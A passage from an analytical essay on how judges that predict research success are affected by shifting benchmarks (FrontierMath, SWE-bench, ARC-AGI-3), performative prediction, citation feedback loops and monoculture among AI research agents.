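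The score needed for success has since risen faster. FrontierMath Tier 4 is Epoch AI's set of research-level mathematics problems. The best score was about 5% at its launch in July 2025, according to the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026). Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro raised the record from 19% to 31%. By June 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 88% on a corrected version of the set, as The Decoder reported in *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. A project that scored 35% would have broken GPT-5.2 Pro's record, but a few months later it would have been far behind.

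A change in the definition of success is the easiest change to handle. If developers train a judge to predict a project's score, they can compare the prediction with the score that currently counts as success. If they train it only on whether past projects succeeded, its predictions will still reflect the old definition.

### When a benchmark stops separating systems

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when its scores no longer reliably distinguish the best models and are close to the highest level anyone can expect. If the best models are indistinguishable but their scores are still low, it calls the benchmark stagnated, because a new method may separate the models again.

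They start from the standard error of a score s on n questions, √(s(1−s)/n), and combine two such errors to get the standard error of the gap between the best model and the fifth best. Their saturation index is

S = exp(−R²), where R = gap / standard error of the gap

The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the noise. By this method, 29 of 60 language benchmarks were saturated, and older benchmarks were more often saturated. Keeping the test questions private made little difference, but only four benchmarks were private, so the evidence for this is weak.

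The index depends heavily on Akhtar and colleagues' choice to replace n with its square root, which they made to stop very large test sets from dominating the results. Suppose the best model scores 96% and the fifth best 93% on 500 questions. With the square root, the index is 0.82, which they class as high saturation. With the full 500, it is 0.01, or low saturation. When they checked the effect of using the full n, the benchmarks stayed in much the same order, but only 18.3% stayed in the same saturation class. The finding that older benchmarks are more saturated is therefore more reliable than the count of 29.

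FrontierMath Tier 4 reached this stage in September 2026. The corrected set has 43 problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists two of them as public, which leaves 41 for scoring. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, which corresponds to 40 of the 41. It also solved the last problem that no AI system had solved, and Epoch declared the set saturated. Epoch pools solutions from all models and attempts, so every problem counts as solved even though Astra missed one.

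量子位 reports Tier 4 scores of 90.2% for Claude Fable 5 and 83.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's lead over Fable 5 is three problems, or 1.4 standard errors by the ordinary formula, which could easily be chance. Its lead over GPT-5.6 Sol is 2.3 standard errors, so Tier 4 could still separate Astra from GPT-5.6 Sol. The next system can solve only one more problem than Astra, so a three-point gain on Tier 4 is now impossible, and a judge that predicts one will be wrong however good the project is.

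### What a three-point gain is worth

Suppose a judge correctly predicts that a project will raise a score by three percentage points on a benchmark of 500 questions. The gain is always 15 more correct answers, but what it means depends on the baseline score.

| | From 50% to 53% | From 96% to 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 250 to 235 | 20 to 5 |
| Share of failures removed | 6% | 75% |
| Gain in standard errors | 0.95 | 3.1 |
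| Chance of completing 20 such tasks in a row | almost zero in both cases | 44% to 82% |

If every recorded answer is right, the gain at the higher baseline is worth more to anyone who needs a reliable system, and it is also easier to tell from noise. (Both systems answer the same questions, so the real noise is usually smaller than these standard errors imply.)

Now suppose that 5% of the recorded answers are wrong, so correct answers to 25 questions are marked wrong. This hardly matters at the lower baseline. If the model matches none of the wrong answers, its true accuracy rises from 52.6% to 55.8%, a gain of 3.2 points.

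The result is very different at the higher baseline of 96%, because a model that answers everything correctly scores only 95%. To score 96%, a model must match at least 5 of the benchmark's wrong answers, and to score 99% it must match at least 20. The improved system may therefore have learned only 15 more of those wrong answers. The judge's prediction was exact in both cases, but the score alone cannot show whether the gain from 96% is a large improvement in reliability or worthless.

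### Faulty and replaced benchmarks

SWE-bench had this problem on a larger scale. In this benchmark, a model tries to fix a reported fault in open-source software, and hidden tests check the fix. When it appeared in October 2023, the best model solved 1.96% of the tasks. In August 2024, OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a cleaned set of 500 tasks, and scores on it eventually reached 80.9%. Part of the increase from 1.96% is due to the change in tasks.

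Progress then slowed to six points in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that one of its models, o3, did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. Some tests required a particular function name or checked for features that were not in the task description.

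If no model could pass those 82 tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. A judge that predicted a three-point gain from 80.9% would have predicted 83.9%, slightly above that limit. But models did pass some of them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its written reasoning on one showed that it knew of a required parameter from the software's later release notes. Every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of some tasks. Further gains could therefore come from memorized answers.

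In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the Verified set and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and retracted the recommendation. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates the retraction to 8 July, less than five months after the recommendation.

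Models can pass some of the tasks that OpenAI counts as broken. The lower of OpenAI's two counts is 200 broken tasks, which leaves 531 sound ones. A score of 80.3% is about 587 passes, so the best model passed at least 56 broken tasks. Some broken tasks had tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass. OpenAI competes on these benchmarks and has an interest in how people read them, but its report on the Verified set includes worked examples that others can check. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* also describes that set as flawed.

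For a developer, the effect depended on where a project's gain came from. A project that made models better at programming kept its practical value but lost its most widely recognized proof. A project that made models better at guessing hidden requirements lost nearly all its value, even though it had received the same label. Because popular benchmarks steer what people work on, there may have been many projects of the second kind.

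Faults in a benchmark do not always change which system scores higher. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) studied image benchmarks built by keeping pictures that models got wrong, a method that also collects wrong labels. Accepting a second plausible answer raised the best model's accuracy by 10.5 points on a sample of 598 images. The order of the models changed much less. On one benchmark, the rank correlation before and after correction was 0.90, so about one pair of models in twenty swapped places. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) found that removing wrong labels left one ImageNet ranking unchanged overall, but the ranking changed drastically on the mislabelled images alone. A judge that only has to name the better of two systems is therefore fairly reliable while most of the errors counted against them are real mistakes. As scores approach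 the maximum, a large share of the answers still marked wrong may reflect wrong labels, and the judge becomes much less reliable.

### One model with two scores

A measure can also change when nothing is wrong with its questions. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can work out the rules of unfamiliar puzzle games and complete them efficiently. The score depends partly on the harness, the software that connects the model to the game and controls what information it keeps between moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model writes, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which keeps the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long histories.

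The choice of harness changes which projects look worthwhile. Raising Astra's reasoning effort from low to maximum added 45.2 points on the Standard harness and 0.6 on the other. Someone who wanted to improve a model's reasoning or note-taking would see large possible gains on the Standard harness and almost none on the other.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argues for using the settings in its own products, which raised the older GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. ARC Prize replies that a common interface allows a fair comparison between companies, and that a future general intelligence should be able to manage with it. The two harnesses measure different things, and ARC Prize now reports scores from both. A score is of little use to a judge unless the harness is recorded with it. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number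 came from a harness, not the model* admits that its own coverage had set Astra's 99.9% beside the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol scored with the Standard harness. Much of the apparent progress between those two scores came from the change of harness.

### When the goal itself moves

The definition of success also changes when researchers start to want something else. The people who wrote the Tier 4 problems already know the answers. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) instead uses 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026, and a system must prove or disprove each one in a form that a computer can check. With a budget of $300 per problem, Astra solved two, or 3%, and the other four systems solved none. A three-point gain on this benchmark means about two new mathematical results, whereas a gain of nearly that size on Tier 4 means finding one more answer that was already known.

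Bloom chose the conjectures for their interest and difficulty, and Epoch AI calls the selection highly subjective. The new goal is closer to what mathematicians value, but the label again depends on their judgment of what is important. A skill that raised Tier 4 scores may not help much either, because a numerical shortcut can produce an answer without a proof. The person who wrote the last unsolved Tier 4 problem told 量子位 that AI systems had usually found such shortcuts to his problems, although Astra's solution was close to his own.

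Citations and acceptance can change in meaning even if the rules stay the same. Suppose every paper cites 30 papers from the previous year. In a field of constant size, the average paper receives 30 citations. If the field doubles each year, twice as many new papers cite the previous year's work, so the average is 60. A paper with 60 citations would be well above average in the first field and average in the second. Comparing papers of the same age and subject, as Tong and colleagues did, removes this inflation. But being in the top 1% can still change in meaning as a field grows. The top 1% of 1,000 papers is 10 papers, the top 1% of 10,000 is 100, and readers do not have ten times as much attention.

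When submissions grow, the effect on acceptance depends on whether the publisher fixes the number of places or the acceptance rate. A journal with 100 places accepts 20% of 500 submissions but only 5% of 2,000. If the quality of submissions stays the same, a paper better than 90% of them gets in before the growth but not after. Gong and colleagues attribute their older management judge's inflated top tier to a similar rise in standards. A conference that keeps accepting 20% through the same growth takes 400 papers instead of 100. Accepted papers are still the top fifth of submissions, but if most of the extra submissions are weak, a paper needs less merit to be among them.

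### Relabelling the past

Developers who kept the raw outcomes of old projects can relabel them by today's measure. They need only the scores before and after each project to replace points gained with the share of failures removed. Correcting wrong labels requires the recorded answer to every question, which many published results leave out.

Regrading stored answers can correct scores when the grading program was wrong, but not when the question was. The changelog of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records one fault of each kind, both found in January 2026. For one problem, the grading program was faulty, so Epoch regraded the stored answers and gave five model versions credit they had earned. For the other, the question itself was wrong, so the stored answers were to a different problem and Epoch had to run the models again. It reran only those that had scored above 10%, so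 weaker models kept their old result.

Changes to the conditions of a test raise the same difficulty. In November 2025, Epoch gave models ten times as much text to work with and reran only some recent, strong ones. A game played on ARC-AGI-3's Standard harness does not show which moves the model would have made with its earlier reasoning available. Rescoring also does not remove the effect of memorized answers, because a fix that a model recalled can be identical to one it worked out. Stored answers to Tier 4 problems do not include proofs of open conjectures.

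Relabelling old results by a higher bar can also destroy information. Every early Tier 4 result is a failure when measured against 97.6%, so a judge trained on those labels would learn nothing from GPT-5.2 Pro's jump from 19% to 31%. Keeping the scores would preserve that jump, which removed about 15% of the remaining failures. But developers would then have to decide whether the judge should learn what counted as an advance at the time or what would be useful now. An early project may deserve credit for making later ones possible even if its result is now trivial.

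Even perfect relabelling only brings the record up to today's standard, but a new project will have to meet the standard in force when it ends. A team that began a 14-month project on FrontierMath Tier 4 when the benchmark launched would have finished as it became saturated. Few people expected this. In May 2026, traders in Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* put the chance of a score of 90% or more by the end of the year at about 4%, and Astra passed 90% in September.

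Relabelling also cannot supply outcomes for projects that people dropped early or never started because the old measure rated them badly.

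## How a judge's choices change the data it learns from

The patterns in a judge's records may change once people act on its forecasts. For example, a project may succeed because a favourable forecast attracted better researchers. Economists recognised this problem when governments began using statistical models to choose policies.

### The Lucas critique

Economic models of the early 1970s implied that a government could permanently raise output by accepting higher inflation, because the two had tended to rise together. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, Lucas (1976) showed that such a pattern could be real and still be no guide to policy, an argument economists call the Lucas critique.

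In his example, sellers know the price of their own goods but not the general price level. When their price rises more than they expected, they attribute part of the rise to stronger demand for their goods and produce more. In simplified form:

output above trend = c × (inflation − expected inflation)

Suppose c is 0.5 and people expect 2% inflation. In a year with 4% inflation, output is 1% above trend. An economist who studied many years when people expected 2% would find that each extra point of inflation came with half a point of extra output. Now suppose the government keeps inflation at 4% permanently. People come to expect 4%, so the extra output is 0.5 × (4 − 4) = 0. The equation still holds, but the pattern the economist measured depended on expectations, and the new policy changed them.

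Lucas accepted that these models forecast well in the short run. Forecasters were already adjusting them for recent errors, as in the intercept corrections described earlier. But he argued that the models could not validly be used to compare policies, however accurate their forecasts, because accuracy under one policy is no evidence of how people would behave under another.

A research funder faces the same difficulty. Its records of data-collection projects come from years when it rarely paid for them. If it announces that it now favours them, experienced teams may apply and raise the success rate, or applicants may relabel weak projects as data collection, which would lower it. Lucas thought that economists could predict how people would respond to a new policy only if those people knew and understood it. By that argument, a funder that publishes a fixed selection rule has a better chance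 of predicting how applicants will respond than one that changes its rule without notice.

### Data that depend on the model

In machine learning, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, describe the problem with a distribution that depends on the model. Let θ stand for the model's settings and D(θ) for the distribution of features and outcomes that results when people act on its predictions. A loss ℓ(z; θ) measures the model's error on a single case z, which consists of features and an outcome. The performative risk is the average loss on the data that the model itself brings about:

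PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model would have a lower loss on the data it produced, so that retraining on those data returns the same model. Developers can check stability with the data they have, but to check optimality they would need to know how people would respond to models that nobody has used.

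In repeated retraining, developers fit each new model to the data produced under the previous one. Perdomo and colleagues prove that this process converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

The sensitivity ε is the most that the distribution of data can move for each unit of change in the model's settings. The number γ describes how sharply the loss curves upward around the best settings, and a larger γ means those settings move less when the data changes. The number β limits how much a change in the data can alter the slope of the loss, and therefore how much new data can change the best settings. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If that factor is 0.5, five rounds remove about 97% of the distance. If the factor is 1 or more, retraining may never settle.

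### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating forecasts

Suppose a judge forecasts that a share θ of the projects in a direction will succeed. After people respond to the forecast, the actual success rate is

a + bθ

Here a is the success rate when the forecast is zero, and b is how many points the rate changes for each point added to the forecast. If b is positive, the forecast is partly self-fulfilling, perhaps because a good forecast attracts stronger teams. If b is negative, the forecast is partly self-defeating, as when a good forecast causes crowding.

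Retraining sets the next forecast equal to the latest success rate. At a stable point the two are equal, so θ = a + bθ and θ = a/(1 − b). Each round multiplies the distance from this point by b, so the forecasts converge when |b| is below 1. The general condition gives the same result for squared-error loss, where β and γ are both 2 and ε is |b|.

The table gives successive forecasts, in percent, for a = 0.2 and a first forecast of 20%.

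| Forecast | b = 0.5 | b = −0.5 | b = −1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Second | 30 | 10 | 0 |
| Third | 35 | 15 | 20 |
| Fourth | 37.5 | 12.5 | 0 |
| Long run | 40 | 13.3 | alternates between 20 and 0 |

In the last column, the formula gives −4% for the second forecast, but a success rate cannot fall below zero. A forecast of 20% draws in so many researchers that nothing succeeds. The retrained judge then forecasts 0%, the researchers leave, and the success rate returns to 20%.

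Even in this case, the judge can make an accurate forecast. If it forecasts 9.1%, then 9.1% of projects succeed. Retraining doesn't reach that forecast because it overcorrects. If developers instead move the forecast halfway towards each new success rate, it goes from 20% to 10%, then to 9%, then to 9.1%.

Long before machine learning, economists debated whether such forecasts exist. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts that Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that an influential economic forecast would necessarily invalidate itself. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, proved that a correct public forecast exists if the outcome changes continuously with the forecast. On a graph of outcome against forecast, a continuous curve from the left side of a square to the right side must meet the diagonal, where the two are equal.

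Research funding often breaks this condition. If a funder pays for only the 20 highest-ranked of 100 proposals, a tiny change in a forecast can decide whether a project gets any money. Perdomo and colleagues give an extreme example in which a project fails if its forecast is 50% or more and succeeds otherwise. No single forecast is correct, and retraining alternates between 0% and 100% forever. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that a forecaster can still be right on average by choosing at random between forecasts. In the extreme example, the judge could forecast 49.9% or 50% with equal probability, and about half the projects would succeed.

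### Why an accurate judge can still choose badly

Suppose a funder supports whichever of two directions its judge ranks higher. Support attracts stronger teams and raises the success rate from 20% to 40% in direction A, and from 30% to 60% in direction B. Other researchers keep working in the unsupported direction, so the judge receives outcomes from both.

If past support went to A, the recorded success rates are 40% for A and 30% for B. The judge ranks A first, the funder supports it again, and the new outcomes match both forecasts, so retraining doesn't change them. If past support had gone to B, the judge would forecast 20% for A and 60% for B, just as accurately. But if the funder supports 20 projects, it can expect 8 successes in the first case, where they all go to A, and 12 in the second, where they all go to B.

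Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data a stable model produces never give a reason to change it. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) note that stable models can be far from optimal, and develop methods for reducing performative risk directly.

A low performative risk does not guarantee good choices either. If a project succeeds with probability s, the average squared error of a forecast θ is s(1 − s) + (s − θ)². In the self-fulfilling case, s is 0.2 + 0.5θ, and this simplifies to 0.2 + 0.1θ. The stable forecast of 40% has an average squared error of 0.24, while a forecast of zero has the lowest error, 0.20. But forecasting zero also cuts the success rate from 40% to 20%. The error falls because more projects fail, which makes the outcomes easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this way of reducing error steering,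 as opposed to learning.

Perdomo's 2025 paper gives an example in which well-calibrated forecasts have the highest possible risk. Forecasts are calibrated if, for example, 30% of the projects given a 30% forecast succeed. In the example, the success rate is one point above the forecast when the forecast is 50% or less, and one point below it when the forecast is higher. A judge that chooses at random between 50% and a number just above it is almost perfectly calibrated, but its squared error is about 0.25. Always forecasting 0%, or always forecasting 100%, would reduce the error to 0.01.

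Self-defeating forecasts cause the opposite problem, because they can make useful advice look wrong. If a judge warns that a direction is nearly exhausted, weaker teams may leave, and the remaining projects may do better than forecast. Kim and Perdomo write in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022) that accuracy "can be a paradoxical notion" when predictions determine interventions.

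These problems matter much less when people respond weakly. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the distance between stable and optimal models is at most 2Lε/γ, where L limits how quickly the loss can change with the data. If b is 0.05 in the linear example, the stable forecast is 21.1% and the lowest-risk forecast is 19.4%. A developer needs an estimate of b to decide whether the effect is worth correcting.

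### The loop in research

In research, a judge would rank ideas, and research agents or funders would act on the ranking. The resulting papers would cite earlier papers, and developers would use those citations to train the next judge.

Tong and colleagues trained a judge on citations and then trained an idea generator on its verdicts, which is the first part of this loop. They describe citations as feedback that emerges naturally from interactions within a research community. This is fair for citations made before anyone used the judge, but if many researchers followed its rankings, later citations would partly reflect the judge's preferences.

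Evidence that AI systems affect funding is less direct. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (Ding, Lawson and Shapira, 2026) cites recent findings that AI-assisted proposals to the US National Institutes of Health were more likely to be funded but tended to be less distinct from earlier research. These findings are about AI used to help with proposals, not to rank them. Applicants who use AI may also differ from others in ways that affect their chances of funding.

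The rest of the loop is conjecture. No known published study has followed a judge's preferred ideas through funding, publication and citation into another judge's training data.

A judge's effect on citations would depend on how many new papers follow its preferences. Suppose 1,000 new papers each cite 30 of the previous year's 1,000 papers, 200 of which belong to a direction the judge favours. If the new papers cite the favoured papers and the rest at the same rate, papers in each group receive an average of 30 citations. Now suppose some new papers follow the judge and give 20 of their 30 citations to the favoured direction, while the others still give it 6.

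| Share of new papers that follow the judge | Average citations, favoured direction | Average citations, other papers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 30 |
| 10% | 37 | 28.25 |
| 20% | 44 | 26.5 |

If 10% of new papers follow the judge, the gap between two average papers is about 24% of the higher citation count, below the 30% that Tong and colleagues required for a training pair. If 20% do, the gap is about 40%, and the next judge would learn to prefer the favoured paper. Real citation counts vary widely, so the change would be more gradual. But the example suggests that a judge could affect its own labels if much of a field followed it, and would hardly affect them if only one laboratory used it.

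Generative models trained on their own output depend similarly on scale. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report a proof that retraining such models converges if the amount of generated data in the training set is small enough.

### What music downloads suggest about citations

An experiment on music provides better evidence that signs of popularity can change outcomes. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, let 14,341 people listen to 48 songs by unknown bands on a website and download the ones they liked. They assigned some participants at random to a group that saw only the songs. The others entered one of eight "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song.

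Downloads were more unequal in the worlds with visible counts, and different songs became popular in different worlds. One song that ranked 26th in the group without counts came first in one world and 40th in another. Quality still mattered. The songs that did best without counts rarely did badly in the worlds with them, and the worst rarely did well.

In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts reversed the popularity ranking, so new participants saw the least downloaded songs as the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became partly real over time, but the very best songs recovered. Participants also downloaded fewer songs overall.

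Both studies assigned people at random, so they are strong evidence of an effect in that market. Their relevance to research is limited because downloading a song takes little effort and a listener can judge it within minutes, whereas a researcher who cites a paper may have spent weeks building on it. The results support the idea that a judge's endorsement could raise a paper's citations, but they are not evidence that it could improve the research.

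In the review essay *Data-driven predictions in the science of science*, Clauset, Larremore and Sinatra (2017) warned that predictions of future citations could become self-fulfilling and discourage unconventional work if funders and hiring committees rely on them. Future citations are partly predictable because papers with many citations tend to attract more. They argued from earlier research on citations and careers and did not test a funder's use of predictions.

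### How this differs from gaming

People who want a judge's approval may also try to fool it. Perdomo and colleagues simulated loan applicants who could change some of their features, such as their number of open credit lines, to look less risky. The changes affected the lender's predictions but not whether an applicant would default. Similarly, a researcher could add fashionable terms to a weak proposal without changing the project's chance of success.

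People can also game the measure of success. According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. In the earlier notation, gaming raises the measured payoff m(z) without improving the full outcome z. A self-fulfilling forecast can improve z itself, because a team with more money and better colleagues may do better work. A perfect measure could not be gamed, but it would still record the forecast's effect.

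*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) also distinguishes performative prediction from Goodhart's law. In its example, a forecast of the fastest driving route becomes wrong when so many people follow it that the road gets congested. Travel time is a sound measure here, and no driver is trying to manipulate it.

Citations are a less clear case. If a judge's high ranking brings a paper more readers, its citations may rise even though the paper is no better and nobody has cheated. The judge's forecast has then helped produce the label that confirms it.

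The distinction matters because the remedies can conflict. By Lucas's reasoning, funders should explain their selection rules so that they can predict how applicants will respond. But applicants can also use a published rule to learn which features to imitate.

### Objective outcomes limit the effect

Many research outcomes do not depend on anyone's opinion. A judge's prediction does not affect whether a proof is valid or a program passes its tests. If the same people carry out the same project with the same resources, b should be close to zero. Judges trained on experimental results are therefore probably less exposed to the loop than judges trained on citations.

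A judge's forecast can change how much effort researchers put into each method. If they try 100 settings for the method the judge favours and only five for its rival, the favoured method may win because of the extra tuning, and the next judge will learn that methods of this kind perform better. Developers can correct for this by comparing methods that received equal tuning, but only if the records include the number of settings tried and contain enough such comparisons.

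### Measuring the effect by random allocation

If highly ranked projects succeed more often, the judge may have recognised good projects, or its ranking may have brought them money and attention. Ordinary records are usually not enough to separate these causes. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that researchers can separate them if the judge's forecasts had a suitable random component and were recorded along with the outcomes. This is not guaranteed if the forecasts vary smoothly and contain no randomness.

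The comparison should include cases in which nobody uses the judge. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) points out that the framework of Perdomo and colleagues cannot express the effect of using a model compared with using none, because it covers only models in use.

Suppose a funder has 400 proposals with similar forecasts, supports 200 of them chosen at random, and can observe what happens to the rest. If 40% of the supported projects succeed and 30% of the others do, support adds an estimated 10 percentage points, with a standard error of 4.7 points. With only 20 projects in each group, the standard error would be about 15 points. A small funder would therefore need to collect results for many years or pool its data with others.

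This experiment measures the effect of money. To measure the effect of the forecast alone, the funder could give every project the same support but, for only half of them, show the judge's score to the team and its potential collaborators. To estimate b, the funder could vary the scores slightly at random, after telling participants it would. In the self-fulfilling example, a forecast of 30% leads to a success rate of 35%, and a forecast of 50% leads to 45%. A 20-point rise in the forecast raises the success rate by 10 points, so b is 0.5 and the stable forecast is 40%. The funder can calculate the stable forecast this way without waiting for several rounds of retraining.

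Without random allocation, even a large dataset may leave it uncertain whether an intervention worked. In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (2023), Perdomo and colleagues studied a system that warned schools which students might drop out. If the warnings helped, some students predicted to drop out should have graduated instead, making the predictions less accurate. The system accurately ranked students by risk, but even with nearly a decade of data, the researchers could not rule out that it had no effect on graduation.

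Randomly allocating support to individual projects also misses effects on a whole research direction. If a judge's support makes a direction fashionable, projects that lost the lottery may attract better researchers too, so comparing them with the winners will understate the effect of support. Crowding can also distort the comparison, because supported projects may compete with the others for the same staff or discoveries. A funder could randomise entire subfields instead, but 400 projects in ten subfields would then give only ten independent units to compare.

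## What happens when many AI researchers share one judgment

A mistaken judgment does limited harm when one laboratory follows it, because other laboratories try other things. If thousands of AI agents choose projects with the same model, they all make the same mistakes, and nobody produces the results that would reveal them. The funder in the earlier example never learned that data-collection projects had become the better choice, because it had stopped paying for them. Suppose ten such funders choose independently, and each has a 20% chance of backing data collection. The chance that at least one backs it is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%, compared with 20% if all ten follow the same judgment.

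### Why agreement can be costly

The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) that a scientific community may do best when some members work on a less promising approach. Suppose 20 researchers want to solve one problem. Direction A has a 60% chance of being workable, and direction B has an independent 40% chance. Each researcher in a workable direction has a 20% chance of finding the solution. If all 20 choose A, the chance that someone solves the problem is 0.6 × (1 − 0.8²⁰), or 59%. If 12 choose A and 8 choose B, the chance rises to 71%, because the last eight researchers would add little to A even though it is the better direction.

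Kitcher also saw that the desire for credit can spread researchers out. If everyone works on A, each researcher has about a 3% chance of getting the credit. The first to move to B has an 8% chance of solving the problem there, and still expects more credit than by staying, even after splitting it whenever A also succeeds. AI agents that all work towards one shared score have no such reason to leave a crowded direction unless their developers give them one.

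Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that a shared algorithm can do harm even when it is more accurate than the judgments it replaces. In their model, employers take turns hiring from the same candidates. Each employer may do better by switching to the algorithm, yet the average quality of all hires can fall when every employer switches, because they no longer assess candidates independently.

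Suppose two funders each back one of two research directions, and only one direction is productive. If both follow a shared judge who picks correctly 70% of the time, the chance that at least one backs the productive direction is 70%. If each relies on its own staff, who pick correctly 60% of the time and work independently, the chance is 1 − 0.4², or 84%. But the shared judge leads more funders to the productive direction on average, 1.4 compared with 1.2. Sharing a judge is therefore better if every additional project adds value, and worse if the field mainly needs someone to find out which direction works.

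### The effective number of attempts

Suppose n agents each estimate how valuable a direction is. Their errors have variance σ², and the errors of any two agents have correlation ρ. The variance of their average is

(σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The average of m independent estimates has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent agents:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

| Agents | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 |
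|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.3 |

If the correlation between agents' errors, ρ, is 0.3, averaging the judgments of a thousand agents reduces error about as much as averaging those of 3.3 independent agents. Adding more agents never raises that number above 1/ρ, because the error they share does not average out. Reducing the correlation from 0.3 to 0.1 triples the limit.

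The formula is exact for averages but too pessimistic for a search that needs only one success. Suppose that with probability 0.3 all thousand agents make the same attempt, and otherwise they make a thousand independent ones. Each attempt has a 10% chance of success. The correlation between any two outcomes is again 0.3, but the chance of at least one success is 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 1, or 73%. Matching that would take 12 or 13 independent attempts, which is more than the formula implies but still far fewer than a thousand.

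The studies below measure how similar topics, hypotheses or methods are, which is only indirect evidence about whether projects will fail together. None of them measures ρ for the outcomes of AI agents' research.

### Whether AI has narrowed published science

The largest study covers 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025 (Hao, Xu and colleagues, *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, *Nature*, 2026). The researchers used a language model to identify 310,957 papers that applied AI methods, or 0.75% of the total. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times more papers, received 4.84 times more citations and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier. The advantages in output and citations remained when the researchers compared scientists with similar early careers.

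To measure breadth, Hao and colleagues converted each paper into a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar topics lie close together. They then drew batches of papers and measured the diameter of the region each batch covered. The median diameter was 4.63% smaller for AI papers than for others. The gap appeared in all six fields and in more than 70% of the 200-plus subfields. They also report 22% less engagement among scientists in follow-on work. They attribute the narrowing to a shift towards topics with the most data.

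The 4.63% is a difference between two groups of papers, so it does not show that science as a whole now covers fewer topics. Papers that use related methods may also look alike for that reason alone, and a comparison with papers that share some other method would help test this. Most of the AI in the study was older data-analysis tools, such as image classifiers, which do not recommend projects, so the study is better evidence about the effects of sharing a tool than about the effects of relying on the same judgment to choose projects.

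Ding and colleagues found that papers using AI tended to be more novel and more cited than others. The field could still be getting narrower. If a hundred teams apply the same new technique, each paper can differ from all earlier work but resemble the other ninety-nine.

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, tracked 38.9 million papers in medicine and social science from 2010 to 2025. After language models came into wide use, the range of topics in medicine expanded and then contracted. The timing is consistent with an effect of language models, but the end of the surge in pandemic research could have had a similar effect.

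### Whether different models have different ideas

A developer might hope to avoid monoculture by using models from several companies. In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models from Anthropic, Google, Moonshot AI and OpenAI. Each model read 50 papers on AI for materials science and 52 on biology, and proposed a new hypothesis to extend each one. The researchers repeated this ten times per model and paper.

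The Vendi score measures how many distinct hypotheses a set contains. For ten hypotheses, it ranges from 1 if they are identical to 10 if they have nothing in common. On the materials science papers, ten hypotheses from a single model scored 2.9, and one hypothesis from each of ten models scored 3.6. On the biology papers, the score rose from 2.6 to 3.1. Ten hypotheses about ten different papers scored 6.5 in materials science and 7.4 in biology, so switching from one model to ten closed about a fifth of the gap in materials science and a tenth in biology.

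Part of this agreement comes from the task. Bisht and colleagues asked for a hypothesis that addressed a gap identified in the paper, and most papers identify only a few. They did not give the same task to human researchers, who might also have converged. Bisht and colleagues suspect that developers' training methods reduce variety by rewarding answers that human raters find familiar, but they did not test this.

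Bao and colleagues obtained a more favorable result for reasoning models. They gave 26 models from eight providers the background and central puzzle of recent preprints, but withheld the hypotheses. Ordinary chat models proposed very similar ideas. Reasoning models' ideas differed more from one another, from those of the chat models and from the hypotheses in the preprints. Model size did not explain the difference, and models from the same company were no more alike than models from different companies.

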